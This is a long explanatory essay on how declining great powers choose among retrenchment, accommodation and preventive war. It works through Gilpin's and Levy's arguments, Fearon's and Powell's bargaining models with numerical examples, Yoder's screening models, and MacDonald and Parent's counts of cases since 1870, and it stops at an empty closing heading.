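# Retrenchment and accommodation by declining great powers as alternatives to preventive war

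## What a great power in decline can do

Retrenchment and accommodation are two peaceful ways a great power can respond when a rival is gaining on it. A state retrenches when it deliberately reduces the overall cost of its foreign policy, for instance by bringing troops home, shrinking its army or leaving an ally to defend a region. It accommodates when it makes concessions to the rising power to settle a dispute or win its goodwill, a policy whose older name is appeasement. The violent alternative is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Thucydides, the Athenian historian, traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of a growing Athens, and many later theorists have treated his explanation as the rule for declining powers.

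### Growing and still losing ground

Decline here is relative. A declining power is one whose share of the great powers' total strength is falling, even if its absolute strength is growing, and a rising power is one whose share is increasing. In an invented example, state A starts as the largest economy and state B as the second largest, with output in arbitrary units.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
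|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 300 | 330 | 363 |
| Output of B | 250 | 340 | 460 |
| Output of all other great powers | 450 | 530 | 629 |
| A's share of the total | 30.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| B's share of the total | 25.0% | 28.3% | 31.7% |

A's output rises by 21 per cent over the ten years, but B's rises by 84 per cent, and A's share of the total falls from 30 per cent to 25. A's decline is relative rather than absolute, because its own output never shrinks in the table. In year 5 B overtakes A in rank, which political scientists call an ordinal transition. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent define "acute relative decline" as a great power's loss of a place in the GDP ranking for five years or more. The depth of A's decline is the share it loses in the five years after the transition, here 2.5 percentage points.

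MacDonald and Parent measure decline by a state's rank in share of GDP, which is easy to compare across countries and decades. In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian Philip Zelikow (2019) objects that leaders act on what they believe about the future. He points out that the measure leaves out Germany before 1914, which had not fallen in rank but whose leaders were watching Russia's army and railways grow and thought their own position was becoming untenable.

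### Preventive and pre-emptive war

The usual account of why a declining state might attack also centers on perception. The political scientist Jack Levy traces the motive to leaders' belief that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of what will follow. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), he argues that the strength of the motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how good the chances are of winning now at an acceptable cost. If the leaders of A had the table above as a forecast in year 0, it would give them only the first two. They would still have to guess whether B will ever attack and whether A would win today.

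Declining great powers fear defeat, and Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, adds that they expect to bargain from a weaker position each year against a rival whose demands keep growing. He summarizes this logic as "better now than later".

Pre-emptive war differs from preventive war, although newspapers and governments often use the terms interchangeably. A state pre-empts when it believes an attack is imminent and wants to strike first. Levy illustrates the difference with two Israeli attacks. The 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was pre-emptive, whereas the 1981 bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor was preventive, because it was meant to stop Iraq from crossing a threshold of power later on. A state that pre-empts may not want war at all but feel forced into it, while a state that starts a preventive war wants to fight under present conditions.

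Nobody can tell whether a war was preventive from who fired first; only evidence of what leaders thought can show that. In Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that others would be blamed. Levy also doubts that any war has been purely preventive, and he can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause war. Anyone counting preventive wars therefore has to judge how strong that motive must be for a war to qualify.

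### The list of options

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) contains the fullest early catalogue of responses to decline. It describes a declining power's problem as a gap between its commitments and the resources that support them, which the state can address by increasing its resources or reducing its commitments.

A declining great power can raise more resources. Governments have mostly done this through taxes, tribute from weaker states or inflation, and people resist all three. The French monarchy raised taxes to meet the British challenge, which helped bring on the Revolution. Gilpin thinks the best solution would be to use existing resources more efficiently, but that ageing societies seldom manage it because the people who profit from the old arrangements defend them.

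Or it can cut costs. The most drastic way is to fight the rising power and remove the reason for the costs, as Sparta tried to do with Athens. A state may also expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, which Gilpin takes to be the point of Rome's later conquests; the danger is that each new frontier needs guarding too. The remaining course is to reduce commitments, and here he describes three methods:

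- The state can simply give something up. The Byzantine Empire withdrew from its exposed western provinces and consolidated in the east, and Gilpin credits this with part of its thousand-year survival.
- It can share the load with less threatening powers. Under the Nixon doctrine the United States tried to shift part of the burden of defending the international status quo to other states.
- It can make concessions to the rising power itself, as Britain did in the 1890s when it settled the border between Venezuela and British Guiana in accordance with American wishes.

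This scheme does not list containment separately, but Levy names it among the alternatives to preventive war, along with arming, finding allies, covert action and economic renewal. A state that contains a rival accepts the rival's existence and tries to limit how the rival can use its strength. In its rapprochement with Communist China, for example, the United States loosened its commitment to Taiwan and sought Chinese help against the expanding power of the Soviet Union. That policy fits equally well under burden-shifting or concessions. Real policies mix the options, and Gilpin presents them as separable only for analysis.

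A declining power can shift its burdens only if another state is there to take them on. The political scientist Kyle Haynes uses the term "successor state" for a country willing and able to uphold a region's order after the declining power leaves. Gilpin sees risks even when such a partner exists. The stronger ally tends to contribute too much, the weaker one may drag it into quarrels, and the partner may grow strong enough to turn on its patron, as the Goths did after Rome had taken them in to guard its frontiers.

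Scholars disagree about what counts as retrenchment. MacDonald and Parent define it by overall cost, which includes anything from a smaller payroll at home to the end of an alliance. Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, finds this too broad to be useful. He looks only at withdrawals of at least some troops from places abroad, and classifies them by whether the power leaves partly or wholly and whether it reduces only its military presence or its economic and diplomatic role as well. In his terms, the United States was "cutting back" in East Asia when it went from more than 51,000 troops in Japan in the mid-1970s to fewer than 46,000 in 1992, while pledging extra aid to nervous allies. The Soviet Union was "delegating" when it withdrew all its troops from Romania by the summer of 1958 but continued to control the country through local rulers. A power that shrinks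 its military, economic and diplomatic presence together is "downsizing", and one that ends all three is "abandoning" the place. The claim that most declining powers retrenched is much stronger if retrenchment means abandoning a place than if it includes modest troop cuts.

### Alone or by agreement

Gilpin treats concessions to the rising power as a form of retrenchment. Separating concessions from retrenchment is useful, as MacDonald and Parent do in *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers* (2021), which puts retrenchment and appeasement under separate headings. A state can close a base or cut its army on its own, but it can accommodate a rival only if the rival is willing to be satisfied. Under Paul's (2017) definitions, a concession without agreement from both sides is not accommodation. Ideological accommodation requires both the established and the rising power to accept the core norms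 of the international order, and territorial accommodation also depends on agreement between them.

Accommodation, unlike a simple budget cut, can fail because the rising power may accept concessions, grow stronger and then ask for more. It has no obvious way to guarantee that it will later keep a promise it made while weaker. Theorists call this a commitment problem, and it is central to the bargaining model of war. Appeasement became a term of abuse after the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. Gilpin thinks this is unfortunate and cites Britain's concessions to the United States before the First World War, which ended a century of hostility.

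The same British case shows that retrenchment and war can go together. According to Gilpin, Britain gave way to the United States in the Caribbean, took Japan as its partner in the Far East in 1902, settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. It did so to concentrate on Germany, with which it went to war in 1914. Russia followed a similar course. After Japan defeated it in 1905, it stepped back in East Asia and settled its old rivalry with Britain. Zelikow argues that its subsequent recovery made its ministers more willing to take a hard line in the Balkan crisis of 1914. A state may retrench in one region to prepare for a fight in another, so counting the states that retrenched doesn't necessarily show how many were peaceful.

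Gilpin admits that critics will deny that Britain followed any conscious policy of retrenchment, and replies that, conscious or not, Britain was responding to the gap between its power and its commitments. That reply is adequate for his purposes, but it fits badly with a definition that requires the reduction to be intentional. Anyone coding cases has to decide how to classify a government that made cuts in response to one crisis after another without planning to retrench.

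### The case for expecting the worst

Gilpin is pessimistic about most of these options. He calls retrenchment "a hazardous course for a state" and one "seldom pursued by a declining power". Retrenchment signals weakness, so allies who sense that their protector is fading seek the best deal they can get from the rising power, and rivals take advantage. Waiting does not help, because a state loses even more prestige if it retreats under threat or after a defeat. Since higher taxes, reform, alliances and retreat all seem so unpromising to Gilpin, preventive war remains the "most attractive response", and he writes that when the choice is between declining and fighting, "statesmen have most generally fought".

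These sentences are still cited, but they are more absolute than the rest of the chapter. Gilpin supports them with examples rather than a count of cases, and he also says that raising resources and cutting costs have both worked to some degree at times. His prime example of successful retrenchment is Britain before 1914.

Other theorists reached similar conclusions. Dale Copeland holds that the deeper a state expects to fall, the harsher its actions are likely to be, and that it cannot safely win goodwill through concessions to a rival whose later promises it has no reason to trust. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) states the strict realpolitik position that a declining dominant power should launch a preventive war as a prudent long-term policy, but adds that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. Policymakers worry less about war than about the space a retreating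 power leaves behind. President Biden said in July 2022 that the United States would not walk away from the Middle East and leave a vacuum for China, Russia or Iran to fill.

Another pessimistic view is that a declining power neither fights nor adjusts, because interest groups, bureaucracies and narrow governing coalitions protect the spending and commitments that benefit them. MacDonald and Parent (2018), in *Twilight of the Titans*, call this domestic dysfunction and expect such a state to carry on as before until it can no longer afford to. They rightly distinguish this from the preventive-war argument, which predicts that the declining state will attack. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that declining states have mostly responded to a rising power by buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. If so, the record would count against both the preventive-war argument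 and the expectation that declining powers make cuts.

MacDonald and Parent reject both pessimistic arguments. They note that war is among the most expensive and least predictable policies, and that even Sparta, which won its war, never recovered its strength and soon lost to Thebes. A shallow decline does not justify a war, and a deep one usually has social and economic causes that victory abroad would not fix. The rising power also has every reason to wait, so the later war that is supposed to justify an early one may never come. Commitments bring prestige only if a state has the resources to back them. Decline also gives leaders a strong motive to override domestic lobbies, and few states are weak enough to obey those lobbies for long.

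Most of this seems right to the extent that leaders weigh costs coolly. Levy argues that they may not always do so, because research in psychology finds that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and a declining power faces losses. He cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a gamble of this sort. Both sides therefore have a plausible argument about incentives, and they disagree about how often each argument holds in practice. MacDonald and Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and reported that the declining power retrenched in most of them.

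## Why a declining power might bargain instead of fighting

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, some division of what they dispute must leave both better off than fighting would. Any explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two governments did not agree on such a division. For a declining state, his explanation is the commitment problem, meaning that the rising power cannot bind itself to honour today's terms once it is stronger. Whether the two sides can still reach a bargain depends largely on how fast power is shifting.

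### The condition for peace

Suppose that in every period a declining power and a rising power divide a stake worth 1, such as territory or influence over a region. Both value a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain today, a gain in the period after that at 0.81, and so on. Economists call the 0.9 a discount factor. Holding the whole stake forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

The declining power would win a war now with probability p₁. Next period this probability changes to p₂ and stays there. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake for good, and fighting imposes a one-time loss of 1 on the declining power. In Fearon's model, the rising power proposes a division in each period, and the declining power either accepts or fights. The solution works backwards from the next period.

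1. A war next period would be worth 10p₂ − 1 to the declining power. The rising power has no reason to concede more than that, so from then on it offers a share of p₂ − 0.1 in every period, which is just enough to prevent a war.
2. In the present period the rising power may want to be more generous, but it cannot hand over more than the whole stake. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(10p₂ − 1) to the declining power.
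3. A war now is worth 10p₁ − 1. The declining power accepts peace only if 10p₁ − 1 is no greater than 1 + 0.9(10p₂ − 1).

Rearranging gives p₁ − 0.9p₂ ≤ 0.11. For any discount factor δ and cost of war c, the condition is p₁ − δp₂ ≤ (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)², as long as the shares stay between 0 and 1. This is Fearon's condition, written with the declining power's odds instead of the rising power's.

### One large fall or four small ones

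If the declining power's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.54 in one step, the left side of the condition is 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.214. This is almost twice the limit of 0.11, so the declining power attacks. A war now is worth 6 to it, while the best peace the rising power can credibly offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96.

Both sides would do better than by fighting if the declining power permanently kept 65 per cent and the rising power got 35. This split would be worth 6.5 to the declining power and 3.5 to the rising power, which can expect at most 3 from a war. But the declining power knows that the rising power could cut the 65 per cent to 44 next period without provoking a fight.

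Now let the same fall take four equal steps.

| Period | Declining power's chance of winning | Value of war to it | Left side of the condition (limit 0.11) | Share it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 0.106 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 5.6 | 0.102 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 0.098 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 0.094 | 0.84 |
| 5 and after | 0.54 | 4.4 | 0.054 | 0.44 |

The two powers get through every step without fighting. The total loss of strength is the same as before, but in each period the rising power has to make up for only a small part of it, which one period's stake is enough to cover. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's commitment problem to a state about to develop superintelligent AI, which would be a dangerously sudden shift in power.

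In the last column, the declining power receives 0.96, but it would receive only 0.60 per period if its odds stayed at 0.70 forever. It gets more because it is about to weaken, and the rising power makes concessions to persuade it to wait. Those concessions stop once the decline is over, so the steepest drop in the declining power's share, from 0.84 to 0.44, comes when its strength has levelled off. By then it has no reason to fight, because waiting no longer weakens its position. A real government might find that drop much harder to accept than the model allows.

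### How costly the war is and who makes the offers

A more expensive war makes peace easier, but the cost has to be very high before it prevents war after a sudden fall.

| Cost of war to the declining power | Fall from 0.70 to 0.54 in one step | Same fall in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | War | War in the first period |
| 1 | War | Peace, with shares of 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, then 0.44 |
| 3 | War | Peace, with shares of 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, then 0.24 |
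| 6 | Peace, with a share of 1, then 0 | Peace, with shares of 0.46, 0.42, 0.20, then 0 |

The gradual decline becomes peaceful when war costs 0.6, and the sudden one when it costs 6. The simple formula gives 11.4 for the sudden decline, which is wrong because it has the declining power accept a share below zero. Once the cost passes 5.4, a war at odds of 0.54 has negative value for the declining power, so the rising power can take everything next period. The declining power then compares 10 × 0.70 − c from fighting now with the single period's stake of 1, and it keeps the peace if c is at least 6. That is more than half the value of holding the entire stake forever. Many nineteenth-century wars did not cost that much, though a nuclear war presumably would.

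The table also shows that the declining power gets less from peace as war becomes more expensive. A state that dreads war will concede more before it fights, and the rising power in this model demands as much as it can get.

The political scientist Robert Powell published a similar model of preventive war in 1999 and later derived a condition for war that does not depend on who makes the offers. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining must break down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Under this condition, war requires a larger shift in power than under Fearon's. Suppose that war costs the rising power 1 as well and that the declining power makes the offers. The declining power can then keep the savings from peace, and the limit rises from 0.11 to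 0.29. The sudden fall to 0.54, which scored 0.214, no longer leads to war. Only a fall below about 0.46 would.

So the war in the example comes partly from the speed of decline and partly from the assumption that the rising power will leave the declining power no better off than if it had fought. That assumption is reasonable when the rising power can present the declining power with a fait accompli. It is less convincing when the declining power still sets the terms, for instance because it holds the disputed territory or leads the alliance.

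The result also depends on how much the two sides care about the future. If the discount factor alone rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the example, the limit falls to about 0.010, while the value for the first of the four small steps is now 0.047. Even the gradual decline then ends in war, because a one-off cost of 1 is tiny relative to a prize now worth 100. Powell points out this feature of fixed costs and prefers to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction of the stake. If it destroys a tenth and both states are very patient, a fall of about 11 percentage points in one period is enough to cause war, while four steps of 4 points each are not. The contrast between sudden and gradual decline remains, but the exact numbers depend heavily on how the model represents the cost of war.

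### Fear of the peace

Fearon argues that the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. In his model, the two governments can end up at war even if neither expects a later attack, they agree about who would win, and they understand each other's motives perfectly.

Fearon illustrates this with 1914. Austrian and German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary from within, even if it never attacked. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in return for peace, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so he concludes that fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war alone. Levy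 is also doubtful about purely preventive wars.

In the model, the rising power may gain by limiting its own growth, because that can save it from attack. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that won territory was expected to let others make matching gains, weakening their motive to strike. The declining power could also solve the problem if it could commit itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, because its bargaining position would then not collapse. But when next period comes, it will prefer the worse terms to war, and its rival can foresee this.

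Concessions are also harder to make when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that if each small slice of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side takes one slice after another and the two never fight. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Powell adds that this change has to be fairly large to make war possible if fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the stake. A declining power can therefore retreat peacefully for a long time, though it may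 end up with very little.

### Concessions are not the same as cuts

These arguments concern concessions between two rivals and do not explain why a state would close bases or shrink its army on its own. In Fearon's model, a declining power faces one rival over one stake and pays nothing to maintain its military strength. It therefore has no expenses to trim, and giving up forces without getting anything in return would only lower its chance of winning.

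In the model, a one-sided cut matters only through its effect on later strength. If a state saves money on distant garrisons and invests it at home, it might have a 0.66 chance of winning a war next period instead of 0.54, which in the example would turn a war into a peaceful bargain. Whether cuts really restore strength is a historical question that the model cannot settle. The model also fits poorly with MacDonald and Parent's finding that faster decline brought deeper cuts, since in the model faster decline brings war.

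Taking the cost of arms into account can strengthen the case for war. Powell considers a state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily in every period. If deterrence costs 30 per cent of its income forever, and a war would on average leave it with more than 70 per cent, the state may prefer to fight. President Eisenhower raised this possibility with his secretary of state in 1953, worrying that the cost of staying ready to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell compares only continued deterrence and attack, but a state could also escape the expense through retrenchment, by no longer defending the interest that requires the spending.

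Real declining powers also tend to have several rivals. Treisman (2004) considers it much too strong to presume, as critics of appeasement often do, that conceding to one challenger will encourage all the others to make demands. A state with limited resources cannot fight everyone, and if it buys off one challenger, it keeps more strength to deter the rest. He counts imperial Britain among the successes. His argument comes closer to explaining retrenchment than Fearon's does, because it explains why a state would concede in one place and concentrate its forces in another. It works only if the remaining challengers can see that the state has become stronger against them.

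### Appeasing a rival whose aims are unknown

In Fearon's account, the declining power knows what its rival wants. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining power that is unsure of this, as Britain was in the 1930s. It would rather satisfy a rising power with limited aims than fight it, but it would rather fight one with unlimited aims, preferably soon, since it is getting weaker. Standing firm earlier improves its chances in a war but increases the risk of fighting an unnecessary one.

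In a simplified version, the declining power can either fight now or concede a quarter of the stake to a rival that will fight if refused. Fighting now gives it a 0.70 probability of winning and is worth 6, as before. If the rival's aims are limited, it will stop after taking the quarter, and the declining power will keep 0.75 per period, worth 7.5 in total. If the rival's aims are unlimited, it will demand the rest next period, and the declining power will have to fight with a 0.66 probability of winning. Conceding is then worth 0.75 + 0.9 × 5.6, or about 5.8.

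On these numbers, the declining power should concede unless it is at least 88 per cent sure that the rival's aims are unlimited. If its odds would fall to 0.54 instead, being wrong would do it much more harm, and it should stand firm once it is about 54 per cent sure. Appeasement can therefore make sense even when the declining power thinks it will probably fail, as long as delay doesn't weaken that power too quickly.

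In Powell's full model, the declining power generally makes a series of concessions. Rivals who want little settle early, so those who keep making demands are increasingly likely to want a great deal. Powell's later article traces this process through British records. Soon after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, a senior Foreign Office official, was willing to believe that the annexation might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but he did not want to rush to that conclusion. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told Chamberlain that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Britain fought because it had become more certain that Hitler wanted a great deal. Standard models of war by miscalculation have trouble explaining this because better information always leads to a deal in those models.

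The weak point is the assumption that the declining power would be better off fighting sooner. The *International Security* article *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* rejects the traditional view of British policy as a naive attempt to satisfy Hitler's grievances, and defines appeasement as sustained concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A government may concede in order to rearm. If British leaders expected to be better prepared in a year or two, each concession helped Britain grow stronger instead of weakening it, and Powell's trade-off largely disappears. The same concessions fit either account, so distinguishing them requires evidence of how ministers expected the military balance to change.

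### Finding out what the rival wants

A declining power can learn a rival's aims by making concessions, but this is slow and means giving something up. The political scientist Brandon Yoder has looked for quicker tests. These are hard to find because a rising power with hostile plans has good reason to behave well until it is strong, so good behaviour is weak evidence of peaceful aims.

Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, proposes that a declining power can learn more about a rival's intentions by withdrawing from a region. Even a hostile rival holds back while the declining power's forces are there. Once they leave, a hostile rival is tempted to overturn the regional order, unlike a friendly one. Suppose a declining power initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and that a friendly rival always cooperates. If a hostile rival would cooperate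 90 per cent of the time while the troops remain, its cooperation lowers the estimated chance of hostility only from 50 per cent to 47. If it would cooperate only 30 per cent of the time after they leave, cooperation lowers the estimate from 50 per cent to 23. The declining power can then accommodate a rival that cooperates after the withdrawal and oppose one that does not.

Yoder concludes that what a state learns about a rival by withdrawing is most useful when it withdraws early and from a position of strength. This makes sense because a state that is already weak when it discovers that a rival is hostile can do little in response. Both supporters and opponents of retrenchment, however, tend to see it as a last resort.

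The test works only if a hostile rival moves into the region, and a patient one might leave it alone and wait for a larger gain. The region must also be valuable enough to tempt the rival but not so valuable that losing it would tip the balance of power, which would create the abrupt shift that Fearon and Powell warn about. The model is also weak as an explanation of history. In his 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder examined four cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere and the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe. He found them largely consistent with his models, but he also found that leaders were mostly unaware of the informational benefits. Leaders who were unaware of these benefits did not withdraw to obtain them, so the model may be good advice without explaining why declining powers pulled back.

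Yoder's other model, in *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), leads to almost the opposite policy, in which the declining power applies limited containment, short of war, to a rival that is behaving cooperatively. A hostile rising power might, for example, give up gains worth 4 by pretending to be friendly. It will pretend if this wins it freedom to grow worth 10, but if moderate containment reduces that benefit to 3, it does better to reveal its hostility and face full opposition. A rival that keeps cooperating despite containment is therefore more likely to be sincere.

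Though withdrawal and hedging look contradictory, both give a hostile rival more reason to act now, withdrawal by increasing what it can gain immediately and hedging by reducing what it can gain by waiting. In the hedging model, the resulting signals are informative enough to stop the declining power from escalating to preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Hedging does cause some friction between states whose goals are compatible. *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper by Schram and Yoder, extends the argument to a rising power that chooses how far to challenge the status quo and thereby how much power it gains. The declining power can respond with anything from inaction to full-scale war. The availability of limited measures prevents that war and lets the rising power show its preferences by holding back.

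A rational declining power can still start a preventive war in Yoder's hedging model when it knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own. Fearon assumes this situation from the outset, with two states that want the same stake. A government often knows that it disagrees with a rival on one issue but is unsure of that rival's goals on another. The United States, for example, bargains with China over Taiwan, where each side knows that they disagree, while remaining unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy.

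Yoder has since become more cautious about reassurance, arguing in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that earlier models made credible signals of friendly intent look too easy to send. A friendly state may hesitate to send them because many of them, such as disarming, leave it exposed, and the receiver then cannot easily tell it from a hostile state. The receiver may also not know which issue a concession is about. If a rising power gives way over something it cares little about, its restraint reveals little about its intentions on the issues that matter most to the declining power. Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible, but his argument makes it less likely that a declining power can clearly learn a rising power's intentions by withdrawing or hedging.

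### Governments with their own interests

So far this section has treated each state as a single actor. Chapman, Moser and McDonald (2015), in *The domestic politics of strategic retrenchment, power shifts, and preventive war*, add domestic politics to the choice between retrenchment and preventive war. A small model in Powell's 2006 article shows most easily how domestic politics can affect a bargain. In it, a government shares the country's income with an opposition, and whoever holds office gets the larger part. The government may reject a settlement that would be good for the country if winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power.

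Suppose that the country has a 70 per cent chance of winning and that war destroys a tenth of the stake. War would leave the country with 0.63 of the stake on average, while the rival would concede up to 0.73 to avoid it. But the government keeps 80 per cent of what the country gets if it stays in office and 20 per cent if it loses office. Its chance of staying is 40 per cent after a settlement and 80 per cent after a victory. The best settlement is then worth about 0.32 to the government and war about 0.43, so it fights. The opposition would promise to compensate the government for settling, but could break that promise once in office. If both groups received half of what the country gets regardless of who governed, the government would prefer the settlement.

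This commitment problem is domestic, so a slower decline abroad would not remove it. The argument also depends on the chances of political survival that the model assumes. If victory did not improve the government's chances of staying in office, the case for war would fail, and a government that expected voters to reward it for lower taxes and fewer garrisons would have a motive to retrench. To apply the model to an actual declining power, a historian would need to know how its leaders rated their prospects after a retreat and after a war, which they seldom wrote down.

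## How often declining powers pulled back after 1870

MacDonald and Parent have twice counted how great powers behaved in decline, which is easier to establish than what their leaders hoped to gain. They used eighteen cases since 1870 in their 2011 article and sixteen in their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*. Both times they concluded that most of these powers retrenched and that few went to war around the time they lost their rank. Their counts are the most direct evidence against Gilpin's view that declining states usually fight, so it matters which declines they included and what they counted as retrenchment.

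### How a decline enters the count

Ma (2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese review of the book, describes how MacDonald and Parent identified and classified declines. They started with the list of states kept by the Correlates of War project, an academic database on states and their conflicts, and adjusted it using the economist Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates. This gave them nine great powers: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia (later the Soviet Union), Japan, the United States and China. They ranked these by share of the group's combined GDP and looked for drops in rank that lasted at least five years. They call a decline shallow if its depth is less than 2 percentage points, medium if 2 to 4, and deep if more than 4. State A in the earlier invented example lost 2.5 points, so its decline would be medium.

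MacDonald and Parent could not have used GDP alone to choose their list of great powers. China's economy was larger than Britain's in 1870 by Maddison's estimates, but they count China as a great power only from 1950.

A fall in the ranking also doesn't measure how much strength a state has lost. If the leading state's share falls from 40 per cent to 28 while the second state has 20, the leader has lost almost a third of its share but has not declined under this rule. But a middling state that slips from 10.1 per cent to 9.9 has declined if another state with 10 per cent passes it and stays ahead.

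Ma names eight of the sixteen cases in the book.

| Declining power | Year | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1872 | Shallow decline; retrenched |
| Russia | 1888 | Medium decline; retrenched |
| France | 1893 | Medium decline; retrenched |
| Russia | 1903 | Deep decline; retrenched less than the theory predicts |
| Britain | 1908 | Shallow decline; retrenched |
| France | 1925 | Deep decline; retrenched less than the theory predicts |
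| Britain | 1946 | Highly belligerent, but no preventive war |
| Soviet Union | 1987 | Highly belligerent, but no preventive war |

The first six are the book's case studies. A synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website dates the later French case to 1924. Three of the remaining eight cases must also be British, because another review, Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, counts Britain as the declining power six times. None of the sixteen declines is American or Chinese.

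### What the authors found

In their 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, MacDonald and Parent count retrenchment in eleven to fifteen of the eighteen cases, or 61 to 83 per cent. Four cases are thus open to dispute, and the choice of count affects their other results. For example, they use fifteen when they work out how many retrenching states later regained their rank.

The range is not surprising, given how broadly they define retrenchment. The John Quincy Adams Society's *Parham Analysis* (2024) counts withdrawing troops from overseas, domestic reform, and offshore balancing as forms of retrenchment. In offshore balancing, a great power keeps its forces at a distance and steps in only when needed to check a rising power. Fewer cases would probably meet Graefrath's narrower definition.

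It is hard to tell whether the overall cost fell when a state does several things at once. Zelikow's example is the George H. W. Bush administration, which began large cuts in US defence spending while fighting the Gulf War. It also reduced American forces in Europe but kept American security tied to Europe's through NATO. Zelikow remarks that few people think of this as retrenchment in Europe, though it included many of the measures that MacDonald and Parent describe.

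War broke out close to the transition in one to four of the eighteen cases, or 6 to 22 per cent. If the upper figures are right, and fifteen states retrenched while four transitions came with a war, then at least one case had both, because the two figures add up to nineteen. Russia may be an example, since the book dates its decline to 1903 and Japan attacked it in February 1904. That attack also shows that a war near the transition is not necessarily a preventive war by the declining power.

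The brief compares the behaviour of declining powers with that of other great powers over five-year periods.

| Measure | Declining powers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | Down 0.8% | Up 2.1% |
| Military spending | Up 2.2% | Up 8.4% |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6, in large declines | 1.75, for the average great power |

Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state and 25 per cent less likely to be in one. These figures are relative, so if an average great power had a 40 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given period, a declining one would have about a 30 per cent chance. Declining powers were also markedly less likely to escalate their disputes.

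This lower rate of disputes is the most direct evidence on whether declining states lash out. It suggests that their leaders were cautious in many small decisions, and it is based on more events than the few wars provide. But a state may also start fewer disputes because it has fewer forces to threaten others with, even if its leaders are no more cautious than before. The alliance figure is harder to interpret because an alliance can shift a burden to a partner or commit the state to defending that partner.

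MacDonald and Parent also report that democracies and other governments were about equally likely to retrench. With eighteen cases divided between the two groups, only a very large difference would have shown up.

### What counts as a cut

The brief states that declining great powers "cut their military personnel and budgets significantly faster than other great powers". Declining powers' personnel did fall slightly, but their budgets grew, though more slowly than those of other great powers. An average declining power that began with 500,000 soldiers and a military budget of 100 million would have 496,000 soldiers and a budget of 102.2 million five years later. An average power in the other group, starting from the same figures, would have 510,500 soldiers and a budget of 108.4 million. Most of the gap in manpower comes from the second power's growth, so a government that left its forces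 almost unchanged while its neighbours were arming could look like one that was cutting back.

The brief does not mention adjusting for inflation. If the spending figures are in current prices, a rise of 2.2 per cent over five years could have been a cut in real terms, because prices rising by 1 per cent a year would more than cancel it out.

Military spending can also grow more slowly because of decline itself, without any decision to retrench. In the first five years of the earlier example, A's economy grew by 10 per cent and B's by 36. If both governments had spent a constant 3 per cent of GDP on their armed forces, their military budgets would have grown at those same rates, with no change in A's policy. Comparing each state's military spending with its own GDP would separate this effect from the deliberate reduction that the authors' definition requires.

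The fall in personnel is better evidence of real cuts, but with so few cases, one extreme value can change the average. If seventeen states enlarged their armies by 2 per cent and one halved its army after a war, the average would be a fall of about 0.9 per cent. Declines that follow major wars can distort the average in this way. Britain, for instance, would have demobilised most of its wartime forces after 1945 whatever had happened to its place in the GDP ranking.

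### How much eighteen cases can establish

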